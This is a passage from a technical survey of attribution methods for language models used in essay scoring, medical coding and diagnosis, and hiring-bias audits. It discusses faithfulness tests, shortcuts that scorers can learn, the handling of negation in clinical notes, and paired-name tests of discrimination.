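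Fitting integrated gradients to the graders' highlights worked better, raising overlap to 0.753, lowering the deletion rate and improving agreement with the official scores from 0.739 to 0.771. A board that trains its scorer on such highlights should therefore fit a signal that passes deletion tests, and repeat those tests after training. Vendors can train for overlap with graders, so high overlap alone is no reason to trust a product.

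Sato and colleagues' approach needs graders to mark evidence in every answer. In a follow-up on checking scoring models against their criteria, *記述式答案採点モデルの採点基準に対する整合性の検証* (2023), Asazuma, Funayama and colleagues reduced this work by grouping answers with similar attributions. A person then compares each group with the rubric instead of reading every heat map. They tried this on one exam question with four criteria. A model that predicted the total score looked sound, but the separate model for criterion B, which rewards saying that other people think differently, gave strong negative weight to "Western culture". Those words belong to criterion A and should not have affected the score for B.

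This scorer had a kappa of 0.915, so the problem was hard to detect from agreement alone. Such mix-ups are harder to see when a model predicts only a total score, because words that earn points under any criterion should raise the total. Asazuma and colleagues treat their finding as a suspicion, which a deletion test would be needed to confirm. They also had to choose the number of groups partly by judgement, and an overly broad group can hide several patterns.

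### Whether cited passages determine a grader's mark

All these comparisons assume that the passages a grader cites are the ones that led to the mark, but a grader may form an overall impression first and look for supporting quotations afterwards.

In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) analysed 400 gradings of 100 school essays by ten tutors, who gave marks on ten criteria and linked passages to them. The researchers reconstructed a score for each essay from these records, then tested how it changed when they removed criteria or cited passages. Removing a whole criterion often changed the score a lot, but removing cited passages barely changed it. They conclude that passages may mostly serve to justify a mark after the fact.

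The formula guarantees this result. For each criterion, the reconstruction averages a value over the cited passages, and every passage gets the same value, the tutor's mark divided by the maximum. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for description and cites three passages, the average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.75. With one passage removed, it is (0.75 + 0.75)/2, which is still 0.75. Only removing the last passage changes the result, because the formula then sets the value to zero. Any tutor would show the same pattern, including one who worked out each mark strictly from the passages.

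The study's validation has a similar flaw. The researchers classed criteria as important if removing them lowered the reconstructed score, then confirmed that removing the important criteria lowered it more than removing the others. They acknowledge as a limitation that the tests don't show what caused the tutors' marks.

Other results in the study don't depend on the formula. The numbers of passages cited under each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total marks, and one tutor cited four passages about characters in an essay that got a third of the marks available for characters. Tutors cited specific places for concrete criteria such as accuracy, and made fewer and broader references for abstract ones. They also differed in style. One group cited 1.68 passages per essay for accuracy, and the other cited 0.68.

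To find out whether a cited passage influenced the mark, researchers would have to run a deletion test on human graders, removing or replacing the passage in some copies of the essay and randomly assigning the two versions to different graders. Until someone does this, graders' citations are best treated as evidence of what they consider relevant. That is enough for checking legitimacy, because checking against the rubric concerns which text should count, regardless of what influenced the grader.

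### Length and gaming

Length is the obvious construct-irrelevant influence to look for, but it is only partly irrelevant. Developing an argument takes words, so better essays tend to be longer. Kucia and colleagues compared how strongly length correlated with human grades and with those of Llama 3.1 70B:

| Essays | Human grades | Model grades |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, American school students | 0.71 | 0.47 |
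| DREsS, learners of English as a foreign language | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, English learners | 0.18 | 0.33 |

They suggest that on ASAP 2.0 the model followed the rubric's content criteria more strictly than people did. Random error in the model's grades is another possible explanation, because the model agreed only moderately with human graders, and such error would weaken its grades' correlation with everything, including length. Random error can't explain the result on ELLIPSE, where the model's grades correlated more strongly with length than the graders' did.

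Correlations also can't show what would happen if a student padded an essay. A direct test is to add fluent, on-topic sentences that contribute nothing, then score the essay again. If the score rises, the model is rewarding length. If it stays the same, the correlation probably comes from the content of longer essays. The test works on closed models and needs no attribution method, but attributions can help in choosing what kind of padding to try.

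*A Transformer for SAG* (2022) reports experiments of this type on a short-answer grader. The model tended to reject answers that were missing syntactic or semantic information, so scrambled or empty text did not easily pass. But it had learned from ordinary training that longer answers are more often correct, and the paper warns that real systems need protection against students who exploit this.

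Scorers can fail such tests in two opposite ways. An overstable scorer gives nearly the same grade after edits that turn the essay into nonsense, such as shuffling its sentences or repeating one paragraph five times. An oversensitive scorer changes the grade after an edit that no human grader would care about, such as swapping one word for a synonym. Heat maps help to spot overstability. If the highlights and the grade are the same for an essay and its shuffled copy, the scorer is probably not using the order of the argument. A board should run both kinds of test on its own scorer, since the result for one short-answer scorer is weak evidence about a current language model that marks whole essays.

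Publishing the highlights makes the problem worse when the scorer relies on a shortcut. Suppose 60% of strong essays and 20% of weak ones contain the phrase "critics may object". A scorer trained on these essays may learn to reward the phrase. Once students have seen the highlights, 90% of both groups use it. The phrase no longer indicates quality, but the scorer still rewards it, and weak essays gain the most because more of them have added it. The score is now less valid, even though the attribution is as faithful as it was before.

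Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated scoring seemed to encourage long, formulaic writing with complicated words and little content. Feature-based feedback could have the same effect. Kumar and Boulanger calculate which values of each feature push a score up or down, and what a student would gain by acting on the feedback. In Hemenway and Wolfe's feature set, a word counts as sophisticated if it has more than eight letters or appears on a list. A student who learned that sophisticated words raise the score could score higher by writing "utilization" instead of "use".

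It is better for a board to fix a scorer that rewards shortcuts than to hide the highlights that reveal them. The board can retrain the scorer on padded and formulaic essays with the grades they deserve, and publish highlights only for influences that would still earn credit if every student copied them. If it only hides the highlights, students and tutoring companies can still find many of the shortcuts by trial and error, and the students who don't find them will be at a disadvantage.

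### A procedure for mapping attributions to criteria

Hemenway and Wolfe's mapping depended on one person's judgement. The following procedure applies the same idea to passages but uses independent raters. It assumes that the attributions have already passed faithfulness tests.

1. **Define the categories before computing any attributions.** Use one for each criterion in the rubric, plus "no criterion" and "cannot tell". Mark the criteria, such as organisation, that raters can judge only from the whole essay.
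2. **Choose the essays.** Include every grade, several prompts, and essays on which the scorer and the graders disagreed. If there are too many, group those with similar attributions and sample from each group.
3. **Choose the passages.** From each essay, take the three that raised the score most, the three that lowered it most and three at random. Shuffle them and hide the attribution scores.
4. **Have at least three trained raters work independently.** They read the whole essay, assign each passage to a category and say whether it should raise or lower the grade.
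5. **Measure agreement before the raters discuss anything.** Report it separately for each criterion.
6. **Calculate how much of the influence falls under each criterion,** for each rater separately, and compare the selected passages with the random ones.
7. **Test the criteria that have no location** by reordering, adding or correcting text.
8. **Confirm every suspicious influence with an edit** that changes the passage but leaves the quality of the essay alone.

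With 100 essays, step 4 requires 2,700 judgements. At half a minute each, that is about 22 hours of work, plus the time to read the essays.

The raters should not have to judge how good each passage is. In the corpus Ormerod used, graders agreed well on the overall grade but poorly (kappa = 0.316) on how effective each element of the argument was, so Ormerod left out the effectiveness ratings. Deciding which criterion a passage bears on is probably easier, and step 5 will test this. If raters can't agree about a criterion, the rubric has a problem, and no comparison with the scorer will be informative until the board fixes it.

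For step 6, the share of influence under criterion c is

share(c) = Σ_{i∈c} |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the attribution to passage i. Suppose an essay's evidence has an attribution of 0.9, its thesis 0.4, a transition 0.3 and the phrase "in conclusion, it is clear that" 0.4. One rater puts the last phrase under organisation, so 100% of the influence matches the rubric. Another puts it under "no criterion", which gives 80%. The board should report both figures, because averaging them to 90% would hide the only disagreement that matters. It can then delete the phrase, keep the rest of the conclusion and see how far the grade falls.

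The 80% match rate for highlighted passages should be compared with the rate for random passages, because raters can connect almost any sentence in an essay to some criterion. If they do so for 78% of the random passages, the 80% means very little. A passage can also match the right criterion but move the score in the wrong direction, as when a scorer lowers the grade for a counter-argument that the rubric rewards.

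The procedure can reveal under-representation if the board adds up the shares over all the essays. Suppose the rubric gives a quarter of the marks to the use of evidence, but evidence accounts for 3% of the influence. This might be because nearly all students used evidence equally well, so the board should replace the evidence in some strong essays with irrelevant facts. If their grades hardly change, the scorer isn't measuring that part of the construct, and students can't learn from its highlights how to use evidence better.

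## Attributions for diagnosis and medical coding from clinical notes

Medical coding is the best-studied clinical use of attribution, largely because professional coders have marked the evidence for each code in the records of 302 hospital stays. Coders follow official rules, much as essay graders follow a rubric. Most of the codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), in which I10, for example, stands for the common form of high blood pressure. A coder may have to read thousands of words and choose among more than 140,000 codes. If a model suggests codes, the coder still has to find the passage that justifies each one, and highlights can shorten the search.

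### Finding the evidence for a code

Most earlier researchers explained their coding models by displaying attention weights, without comparing them with other established methods or testing whether they were faithful. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) made both checks in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. They trained a model on about 48,000 discharge summaries from one hospital's intensive care patients. Its encoder turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words, and a final attention layer computes a separate set of weights over the tokens for each code.

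Their explanation method, AttInGrad, multiplies two older scores. For code c and token i, it is

score = a × ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂f/∂xᵢ‖

where a is the attention that code c gives to token i, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token at the input, f is the model's output for the code, ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, and the bars give the length of the result. A token needs a high value on both parts to rank high. Suppose a comma has attention of 0.30 and a gradient part of 0.1, while "pneumonia" has 0.20 and 0.5. Attention alone would highlight the comma, but AttInGrad gives it 0.03 and "pneumonia" 0.10.

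Attention often ranked commas and other tokens without a letter or digit among the most important, although such tokens made up 32.2% of the test notes and only 5.8% of the text that coders had marked as evidence. Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about neighbouring words at the position of a punctuation mark, and that the final layer reads it there. The attention weights would then correctly show which positions the final layer used, but not which words the information came from. Nothing in training forces the encoder to store the information at a particular position, which may be why the quality of attention-based highlights varied so much between copies of the model trained from different random seeds.

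The table shows how well the highlights matched the coders' marks. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten training runs. The fourth column gives the share of codes for which no token scored high enough to be highlighted.

| Model learned from | Explanation | F1 | No highlight | Marked tokens found in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | Attention | 36.6 | 21.1 | 40.3 |
| Codes only | Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 5.2 | 37.1 |
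| Codes only | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0 | 44.9 |
| Codes only, with token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 2.8 | 45.5 |
| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 42.2 | 13.5 | 45.3 |
| Codes and marked evidence | AttInGrad | 43.0 | 1.2 | 46.6 |

Token masking trains the model to give the same output when about 90% of the input is blanked out, which should discourage it from using irrelevant words. Token masking raised F1 by only 0.4 points, far less than the variation between training runs, so nearly all of the improvement came from AttInGrad. Removing punctuation from the highlights raised attention's F1 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's to 42.4, so much of AttInGrad's advantage, but not all of it, comes from filtering out commas.

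Training on the coders' marks raised the F1 of attention by 5.6 points and that of integrated gradients by 0.3. If the model had learned to use better evidence, both should have improved noticeably. Edin and colleagues think that the training mainly made attention a better explanation of the model's predictions and changed little about the evidence the model used. Sato and colleagues found a similar pattern with short exam answers. Training attention on graders' marks made the highlights look more human but no better at finding the words that changed the score.

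In deletion tests, AttInGrad was more faithful than attention. It also beat the gradient methods on comprehensiveness but did slightly worse on sufficiency. These comparisons are safest within one model, for the reasons given in Edin's work on normalised AOPC.

An F1 of 42% somewhat understates the quality of the highlights, because coders often marked only the first mention of a condition, so a highlight on the second counts as an error. But the test set had only 61 summaries, all from the same hospital as the training data. Edin and colleagues also warn against tuning explanations to look right. If a model suggests a wrong code for a bad reason, a convincing explanation must misrepresent that reason, and it may lead a coder to accept the code.

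### What coders mark as evidence

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, compared the evidence marks that two teams of professional coders had made under different instructions. One team marked enough evidence to justify each code, averaging 11.3 marks per document, and the other marked all the evidence it found, averaging 31.4. The smaller set should lie inside the larger one, but it did so for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams had assigned in the same notes. The teams also followed different coding rules, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a model's disagreement with one team's marks does not by itself show that the model is wrong.

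The marks are short, about two tokens on average, and their wording varies much more for some codes than for others. The 133 marks for high blood pressure use only eight different wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN", while the 20 marks for a history of nicotine dependence use 19. One of those 20 covers only a phrase about "the distant past" and leaves out the smoking, so the marked words alone can't justify the code.

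Since a coder often needs only to be led to the right part of the note, Beckh and colleagues replaced F1 with five categories:

- **Exact match:** the model highlights the same tokens as the coder.
- **Proximate match:** every passage the coder marked contains at least one highlighted token, and any other highlights are within ten tokens.
- **Partial match:** there is some overlap, but the model misses a marked passage or highlights something further away.
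- **No match:** the model highlights only other tokens.
- **Empty:** no token scores high enough to be highlighted.

In about 80% of cases, the AttInGrad highlights for the better of two models included at least one token the coder had marked. Sharing one token is a lenient standard, and the token may be only a fragment, such as "pirin" from "aspirin", so Beckh and colleagues recommend displaying whole words. Chance can't explain the result, because five tokens chosen at random from a 2,000-token note would include at least one of two marked tokens only about 0.5% of the time. A program that searches the note for the code's official title is a stronger baseline. It would find "pericardial effusion" without any model, but most codes' titles share almost no words with the evidence, so a fair test of the highlights would concentrate on those codes.

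Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, compared the wording in the "no match" cases and found that about half of the highlights meant the same as the coder's mark. The models tended to highlight every mention of a condition, for example "hypertension" in four places, where the coder had marked one.

The 80% figure is still optimistic in two ways. Beckh and colleagues chose the training runs that had produced the best explanations, whereas a hospital would choose the most accurate model. They also tested only codes that truly applied, 586 in all, of which the better model had suggested 374. Codes that the model suggested wrongly are missing from the test because no coder had marked evidence for them, but these are the suggestions for which a coder most needs a good explanation.

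A newer approach is to have the model quote its evidence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match 200,000 short passages with codes. They then trained it on 248 complete documents to write each piece of evidence before the code it supports. On the discharge summaries and other notes that the coders had marked, it reached an F1 of 57.2 for the codes, compared with 40.0 and 46.0 for two systems built on GPT-5. A coder can easily look up a quoted passage, but the quotation is a rationale, and the code may not depend on it because the model still has access to the rest of the note. To test this, one could replace the quotation with another before the model continues, or delete the passage from the note and run the model again.

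### Why a diagnosis is harder to explain than a code

Clinicians write a discharge summary after the diagnosis, so if the patient had pneumonia, the summary probably contains the word "pneumonia", and that word is the evidence for the code. The coder has to judge whether the record states the condition in a way that the rules accept. Coding is therefore similar to question answering where the answer is in the text.

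A doctor seeing a patient on the first day finds a cough, a fever, a raised white-cell count and a shadow on the X-ray. None of these findings alone establishes pneumonia, because each also fits other diseases. The diagnosis depends on how they combine, how common the diseases are, and what the doctor looked for and didn't find. A heat map could rank the four findings correctly and still not show why pneumonia is more likely than heart failure. Attributions computed for the log-odds of pneumonia over heart failure would come closer to showing this.

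Good results on coding are therefore weak evidence that the same method can explain a diagnosis. For example, a coding model that highlights "pneumonia" has found the right place in the note, but if a diagnostic model highlights the same word, the note probably already contained the answer.

### Risk levels and the cost of mistakes

Many clinical models assign a risk level instead of naming a disease. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four Llama and Qwen models to classify 768 women as at HIGH or LOW risk of diabetes. Each woman's record was a short text listing eight facts, such as her age, glucose level and number of pregnancies. The attribution target was

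S = ln( Σ p(HIGH) / Σ p(LOW) )

where the sums run over different spellings of each word, such as "HIGH", "High" and "high". Adding up the spellings stops the target from changing when the model merely switches to capitals. In every run, the two words together had at least 98% of the probability, so the target left out almost nothing.

The main experiment was about costs. A doctor who thinks a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm should flag a patient when the expected harm of not flagging is greater. If p is the chance of disease, this means p × r > 1 − p, or

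p > 1/(1 + r)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 5%, and if a false alarm is 20 times as bad, it rises to about 95%. Liu and colleagues stated such ratios in the prompt, in three wordings, and raised them from 2 to 20. A model passed if, for most patients, the log-odds moved towards HIGH when the ratio rose for missed cases and towards LOW when it rose for false alarms.

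Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. These were the two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, on the original wording, and both failed after a paraphrase that kept the meaning. In most of the failures, a larger number moved the output in the same direction whichever mistake it referred to. Yet the models' internal states contained enough information for the researchers to predict diabetes about as well as conventional statistical models do, and to tell which mistake the prompt described as worse.

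When the prompt mentioned no costs, the models flagged 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes, but also 51% to 72% of those who didn't. Whether such a model answers HIGH depends on an unstated threshold as well as on the patient, and highlighting the patient's data can't show where that threshold is. A hospital should report these rates next to the heat map. It should also compute attributions for the prompt's instructions, because otherwise the explanation omits any instruction that changes the decision.

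The study included a few heat maps for one patient, made by multiplying each token's internal activation by its gradient. In the plain prompt, her glucose reading of 148 pushed the 70-billion-parameter model towards HIGH. When the prompt said that the two mistakes were equally costly, the reading's attribution shifted towards LOW. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison as "an illustrative attribution analysis rather than a population-level statistical test", so it is not enough to conclude that the added sentence made the model treat high glucose as reassuring. Testing this would require replacing the reading with a normal one in many patients' records, under both prompts, and measuring how far the log-odds moved. The result would still apply only to short lists of measurements, and the model may behave differently on long clinical notes.

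### Task artefacts in Alzheimer's classification

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, also turned tables into text. Their records came from a large American study of Alzheimer's disease and included memory test results, answers to questions about daily life and basic measurements such as weight. They trained ModernBERT to distinguish healthy people from patients, which it did with 72% accuracy.

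To explain the classifier, the paper trains another network that combines six attribution methods into one explanation. A second version adds a sparse autoencoder, which represents the model's internal state as a long list of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature stands for a single concept. The paper reports that the version without the autoencoder focused on task artefacts, such as "instruction counts" and label-like text, while the versions with it highlighted clinically meaningful signs.

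That finding rests on ChatGPT's opinion. For each group of people, the researchers made a file with the highlights from each version and asked ChatGPT which file belonged to the patients and what the highlights had in common. There are several reasons to doubt the answers:

- The files also contained each person's full text, so ChatGPT could recognise the patients from their test results and ignore the highlights. It picked the right file for all three versions in both of the two-group comparisons.
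- ChatGPT's own table lists "intrusion counts", not instruction counts. An intrusion is a word that a patient "remembers" although it was not on the list, which is a genuine memory error and a reasonable thing to highlight.
- In the American data, the group labelled "AD" consisted of people with mild cognitive impairment. The paper explains that the label is only a convenience, but it counts ChatGPT's verdict of Alzheimer's disease as a success.
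- No clinicians took part.

Even if the highlights did fall on artefacts, the explanation may not be at fault. If a classifier relies on artefacts, a faithful explanation has to reveal them, and one that showed only plausible symptoms would hide the problem. ChatGPT judged plausibility, whereas changing the suspicious text and running the classifier again would have shown whether that text affected the prediction. The generated text uses the same sentences for every patient and changes only the values, so a test's name can't distinguish one patient from another. But the model may be unable to interpret the number that follows without the name, so it is better to score the two together.

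The paper's main measure was how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input, and the version with the autoencoder did best. But its explanations were even more stable on records from a Latin American study, where the classifier had no further training and chose correctly between two groups only about 55% of the time. Stable explanations may therefore wrongly reassure a doctor when the model is close to guessing.

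### Negation

Clinical notes are full of symptoms that the patient does not have. Suppose a note says "denies chest pain", and a model estimates the patient's cardiac risk at 0.10. A program deletes parts of the phrase and runs the model again:

| What remains of the phrase | Cardiac risk |
|---|---|
| "denies chest pain" | 0.10 |
| "chest pain" | 0.45 |
| Nothing | 0.14 |

Deleting only the word "denies" gives it an attribution of 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35. Deleting the whole phrase gives the phrase 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04. Both figures are correct, but the first compares this patient with one who has chest pain, while the second compares the note with one that doesn't mention chest pain. The second therefore shows that the patient's denial barely lowered the model's risk estimate. A heat map of single words would still show "denies" as a powerful reason for the low risk.

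Shapley values don't solve the problem. If "denies" on its own leaves the risk at 0.14, its Shapley value is the average of 0 and −0.35, or −0.175. The value for "chest pain" is the average of +0.31 and −0.04, or +0.135. The two values correctly add up to −0.04, but the display marks "chest pain" as a reason for higher risk in a patient without chest pain. Methods without negative scores, such as AttInGrad, can't show whether "denies" raised or lowered the risk.

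The simplest remedy is to treat a negation and everything it covers as one unit. But in a list such as "denies chest pain, palpitations or breathlessness", deleting only "denies" makes all three symptoms appear present, so the program should remove one symptom at a time and leave "denies" with the rest. Replacing "denies" with "reports" is a useful extra test. If the risk stays at 0.10, the negation isn't affecting the model's prediction.

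### Other problems of clinical text

A missing finding can mean that the result was normal, that nobody did the test, or that somebody did it and didn't write it down. One of the diabetes prompts includes the line "Serum insulin: not measured". An attribution to that line does not reflect the patient's insulin level, but it may reflect what the doctor suspected, because doctors order tests when they suspect a disease. If a model gives patients a higher risk whenever the note mentions a test for heart damage, it may have learned to follow the doctor's suspicion, which would make it least useful for patients whom nobody suspects of having the disease.

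Electronic records let staff copy yesterday's note into today's. Suppose "possible pneumonia" appears in four daily notes, although a scan ruled it out on the second day. Deleting one copy at a time can hide the effect of the repeated text, so the attribution program should find the copies and delete them together. The measured effect doesn't show whether the copies should influence the prediction. In this example, the three repetitions add no new evidence, and the original statement is out of date.

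Drug names can reveal the diagnosis. Beckh and colleagues found that models highlighted "acyclovir" along with "shingles", and "ACE", from the name of a class of blood-pressure drugs, along with "hypertension". For a coder, the drug is a clue but not sufficient evidence, because doctors use many drugs for more than one condition. For a diagnostic model, a drug that the patient took before coming to hospital is legitimate evidence of an earlier illness, but one prescribed after the diagnosis only reflects the doctor's conclusion. A model that relies on drugs prescribed after diagnosis will do well on old records and fail on new patients. Developers can try to train the model to ignore drug names, but it is safer to remove everything written after the point when the model would have to make its prediction.

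Billing also shapes the labels, because the codes help determine how much a hospital is paid. They record what the coding rules allowed, which may differ from what a doctor would call the patient's main problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that MIMIC-IV, the largest public collection of hospital records with current codes, contains only discharge summaries, although the coders also used other notes. As a result, many codes have no support in the available text. If the evidence for malnutrition was in a dietitian's missing note, a model trained to predict that code can only learn substitutes, perhaps a long stay or a feeding tube, and a faithful attribution will highlight those. A better attribution method can't fix this because the problem is in the data.

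Wording can be specific to a hospital as well. If heart patients always go to "Unit 7B", a model may learn to associate "7B" with heart disease. At another hospital, 7B may be the maternity ward. Tests on new patients from the same hospital won't expose this, because the shortcut works for them too.

An edit or comparison can check for each of these problems:

| Problem | What to try | What a sound model does |
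|---|---|---|
| Negation | Change "denies" to "reports" | Changes the risk clearly |
| Untested finding | Replace "not measured" with a normal result, then an abnormal one | Responds to the result more than to the mention of the test |
| Copied text | Delete every copy except the latest | Gives nearly the same output |
| Drug name | Remove everything written after the time of prediction | Stays about as accurate |
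| Billing label | Have clinicians diagnose a sample from the full record | Agrees with them about as well as with the codes |
| Hospital's own wording | Replace the names of wards and units | Gives the same output |

### Explaining a diagnosis or summary to a reader

When a model summarises a consultation or explains a diagnosis that a doctor has already made, the reader mainly wants to know where each statement comes from. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (*From Attribution to Abstention*, 2026) tested a way to show this on 1,662 doctor-patient conversations and 1,603 radiology reports. For each token the model writes, a program averages the model's attention over all layers and heads and assigns the token to the source sentence that received the most attention. A summary sentence then cites every source sentence to which enough of its tokens were assigned.

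The summaries came from Qwen3, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, which had extra training on medical data. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the source sentences that supported each statement and classified whether the source fully supported it. Yan and colleagues call a supported statement "faithful", but this differs from an explanation's faithfulness to a model.

| | Qwen3 | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
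|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Claude on sources, radiology (F1) | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| Agreement with Claude on sources, conversations (F1) | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| Statements fully supported when the cited sources were right | 58% | 63% |
| Statements fully supported when the cited sources were wrong | 42% | 42% |

The citations from averaged attention agreed closely with Claude's. Random citations scored about 30, and citations the models named themselves scored only 29 to 42. Averaged attention has proved unreliable elsewhere, however, and this test measured only agreement with Claude about which sentences support the summary. It didn't measure whether deleting a cited sentence would have changed the summary, and Yan and colleagues call the method correlational.

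The lower half of the table matters more to a reader because it shows that about four in ten statements were not fully supported by the source, even when the citation was right. For example, if a summary falsely says that a patient has a collapsed lung, the program can correctly trace that statement to the sentence "no sign of a collapsed lung" in a radiology report. A reader who sees the citation but doesn't follow it may trust the summary more than they would without one. Even a fully supported statement is untrue if the source is wrong, as with the copied note about pneumonia.

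The same attention weights also give each statement a groundedness score, which is high when its tokens attend strongly to particular source sentences. Yan and colleagues used this score to decide which statements to hold back for a clinician to check. With HuatuoGPT-Vision, holding back the lowest-scoring 20% raised the share of supported statements among the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of 100 statements, about 16 of the 20 held back were not fully supported, but neither were about 22 of the 80 shown, so the method missed more than half of such statements. With Qwen3 it hardly helped, raising the share from 62.2% to at most 65% when the program kept at least 40% of the statements, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own model.

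A true statement can also get a low score when the text is written for a patient. For example, "High blood pressure makes a stroke more likely" comes from general medical knowledge rather than the patient's notes, so it may have no strong link to any sentence in them. Such statements need a reference to a guideline. For statements about the patient, the display should show the source sentence beside the claim, so that a clinician can notice a missing "no" without searching the notes.

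## Detecting improper influences in hiring, legal and moderation decisions

A rubric lists what should raise a grade. Employers, courts and online platforms also have to keep some things from affecting their decisions, such as a person's sex, ethnicity or dialect. The lack of a highlight on a name in a heat map is often unreliable evidence that the name had no effect, because a text usually contains several clues to the same fact about a person.

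### A CV with two clues

An invented CV contains a woman's first name and her membership of a women's rowing club. A screening model gives it a score of 3.2. Removing both clues to her gender would raise the score to 3.6, but removing only one would leave it at 3.2.

| Attribution | First name | Club | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Shapley values | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

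When two clues give a model the same information, deleting just one doesn't change the output, as with a claim that an essay states twice. Shapley values split the effect equally between the clues, and the full effect appears only when both are removed.

More interchangeable clues dilute the Shapley values further. With five, each would get −0.08, which a display might not colour at all. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports a similar effect in malware classifiers, where copies of a feature reduced the original's attribution although the predictions stayed the same.

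Removing names from job applications doesn't hide ethnicity or sex from a language model, because real CVs contain many other clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. From the languages alone, Gemini 3 Flash could identify an applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly, but its guesses about sex were no better than with no clues (an F1 score of 0.47). Adding activities raised the score for sex to 0.77, adding volunteering raised it to 0.86, and adding hobbies raised it to 0.98.

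Suppose a model doesn't use the word "woman" but lowers the score for a hobby that mostly women have. If the program that computes Shapley values fills in missing features independently of the rest, "woman" gets zero credit and the proxy goes unnoticed. Filling them in with values that usually occur together gives "woman" credit for predicting the hobby, even though the model doesn't use the word. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this choice a catch-22. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that the Shapley value of a protected feature can't establish equal treatment when other features depend on it.

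If deletion gives the name on a CV an attribution score of zero, this shows only that removing the name and nothing else would not have changed the model's score for that CV. The model may still have used the applicant's sex, and the result is no evidence about other CVs.

A better check removes all the clues to an attribute together, and attributions can help find them. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes models trained to predict an applicant's gender from letters without explicitly gendered terms. SHAP identified the remaining words that revealed gender. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) applies integrated gradients to a recruitment scorer. The 20 most relevant words per CV included gendered terms, and masking these before retraining the scorer reduced the gender information in the system. The method also identified "psychology" for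 women and "engineering" for men. Such words may describe real qualifications, so a scorer shouldn't necessarily ignore a word just because it reveals gender.

### The paired test

The direct alternative to token-level attribution is to compare the scores of two copies of a CV that differ only in the name. Economists have long sent employers matched applications like these to test for discrimination. The test works on closed models, and both copies are ordinary text, unlike a CV with its name deleted.

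Swapping a name also measures a different effect from deleting it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named CVs with nameless copies. One model rated an underqualified applicant lower when the CV had a name, whether male or female. Deletion would therefore give the name a negative attribution in both cases. This looks like discrimination, but the model may treat men and women alike.

Changing only the name in the invented CV would not reveal the problem, because the club would still lower the score. The tester should first change all the known clues together, then each one separately to see which are sufficient.

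Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job adverts. Each pair had the same education and work history, but one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models answered yes or no to a telephone interview. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White applicant got a yes, c the number in which only the Black applicant did, and n the number of pairs, then

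gap = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model.

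By the same formula, a test with 100 pairs and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of disagreement would have a standard error of 2.4 points, which is larger than the gap itself. An employer that tests a dozen CVs will therefore learn almost nothing about gaps of this size.

An average can also hide how a model treats individual applicants. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it favoured the Black applicant in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the White applicant in 1,460. Some of the differences may be random, so a tester should also submit identical copies and measure how often the answer changes.

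In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote nearly a million summaries of CVs for a recruiter, and the researchers ran every version twice. Changing the applicant's name left the facts in the summaries largely stable and hardly affected average length or tone. But the sentence on how well the applicant suited the job sometimes changed a good deal, though no group consistently did worse. These differences made a language model's simulated hiring decisions less stable when it based them on the summaries, an effect that a test comparing only group averages can miss.

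### How the design of a paired test changes its result

Realistic detail can reveal a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used short prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no gap in interview rates. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants. Mentioning a college's alumni network also produced a racial gap, even when the applicant's name stayed the same.

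The models' written reasoning did not help detect race or sex bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, and found no mention of either in the reasoning.

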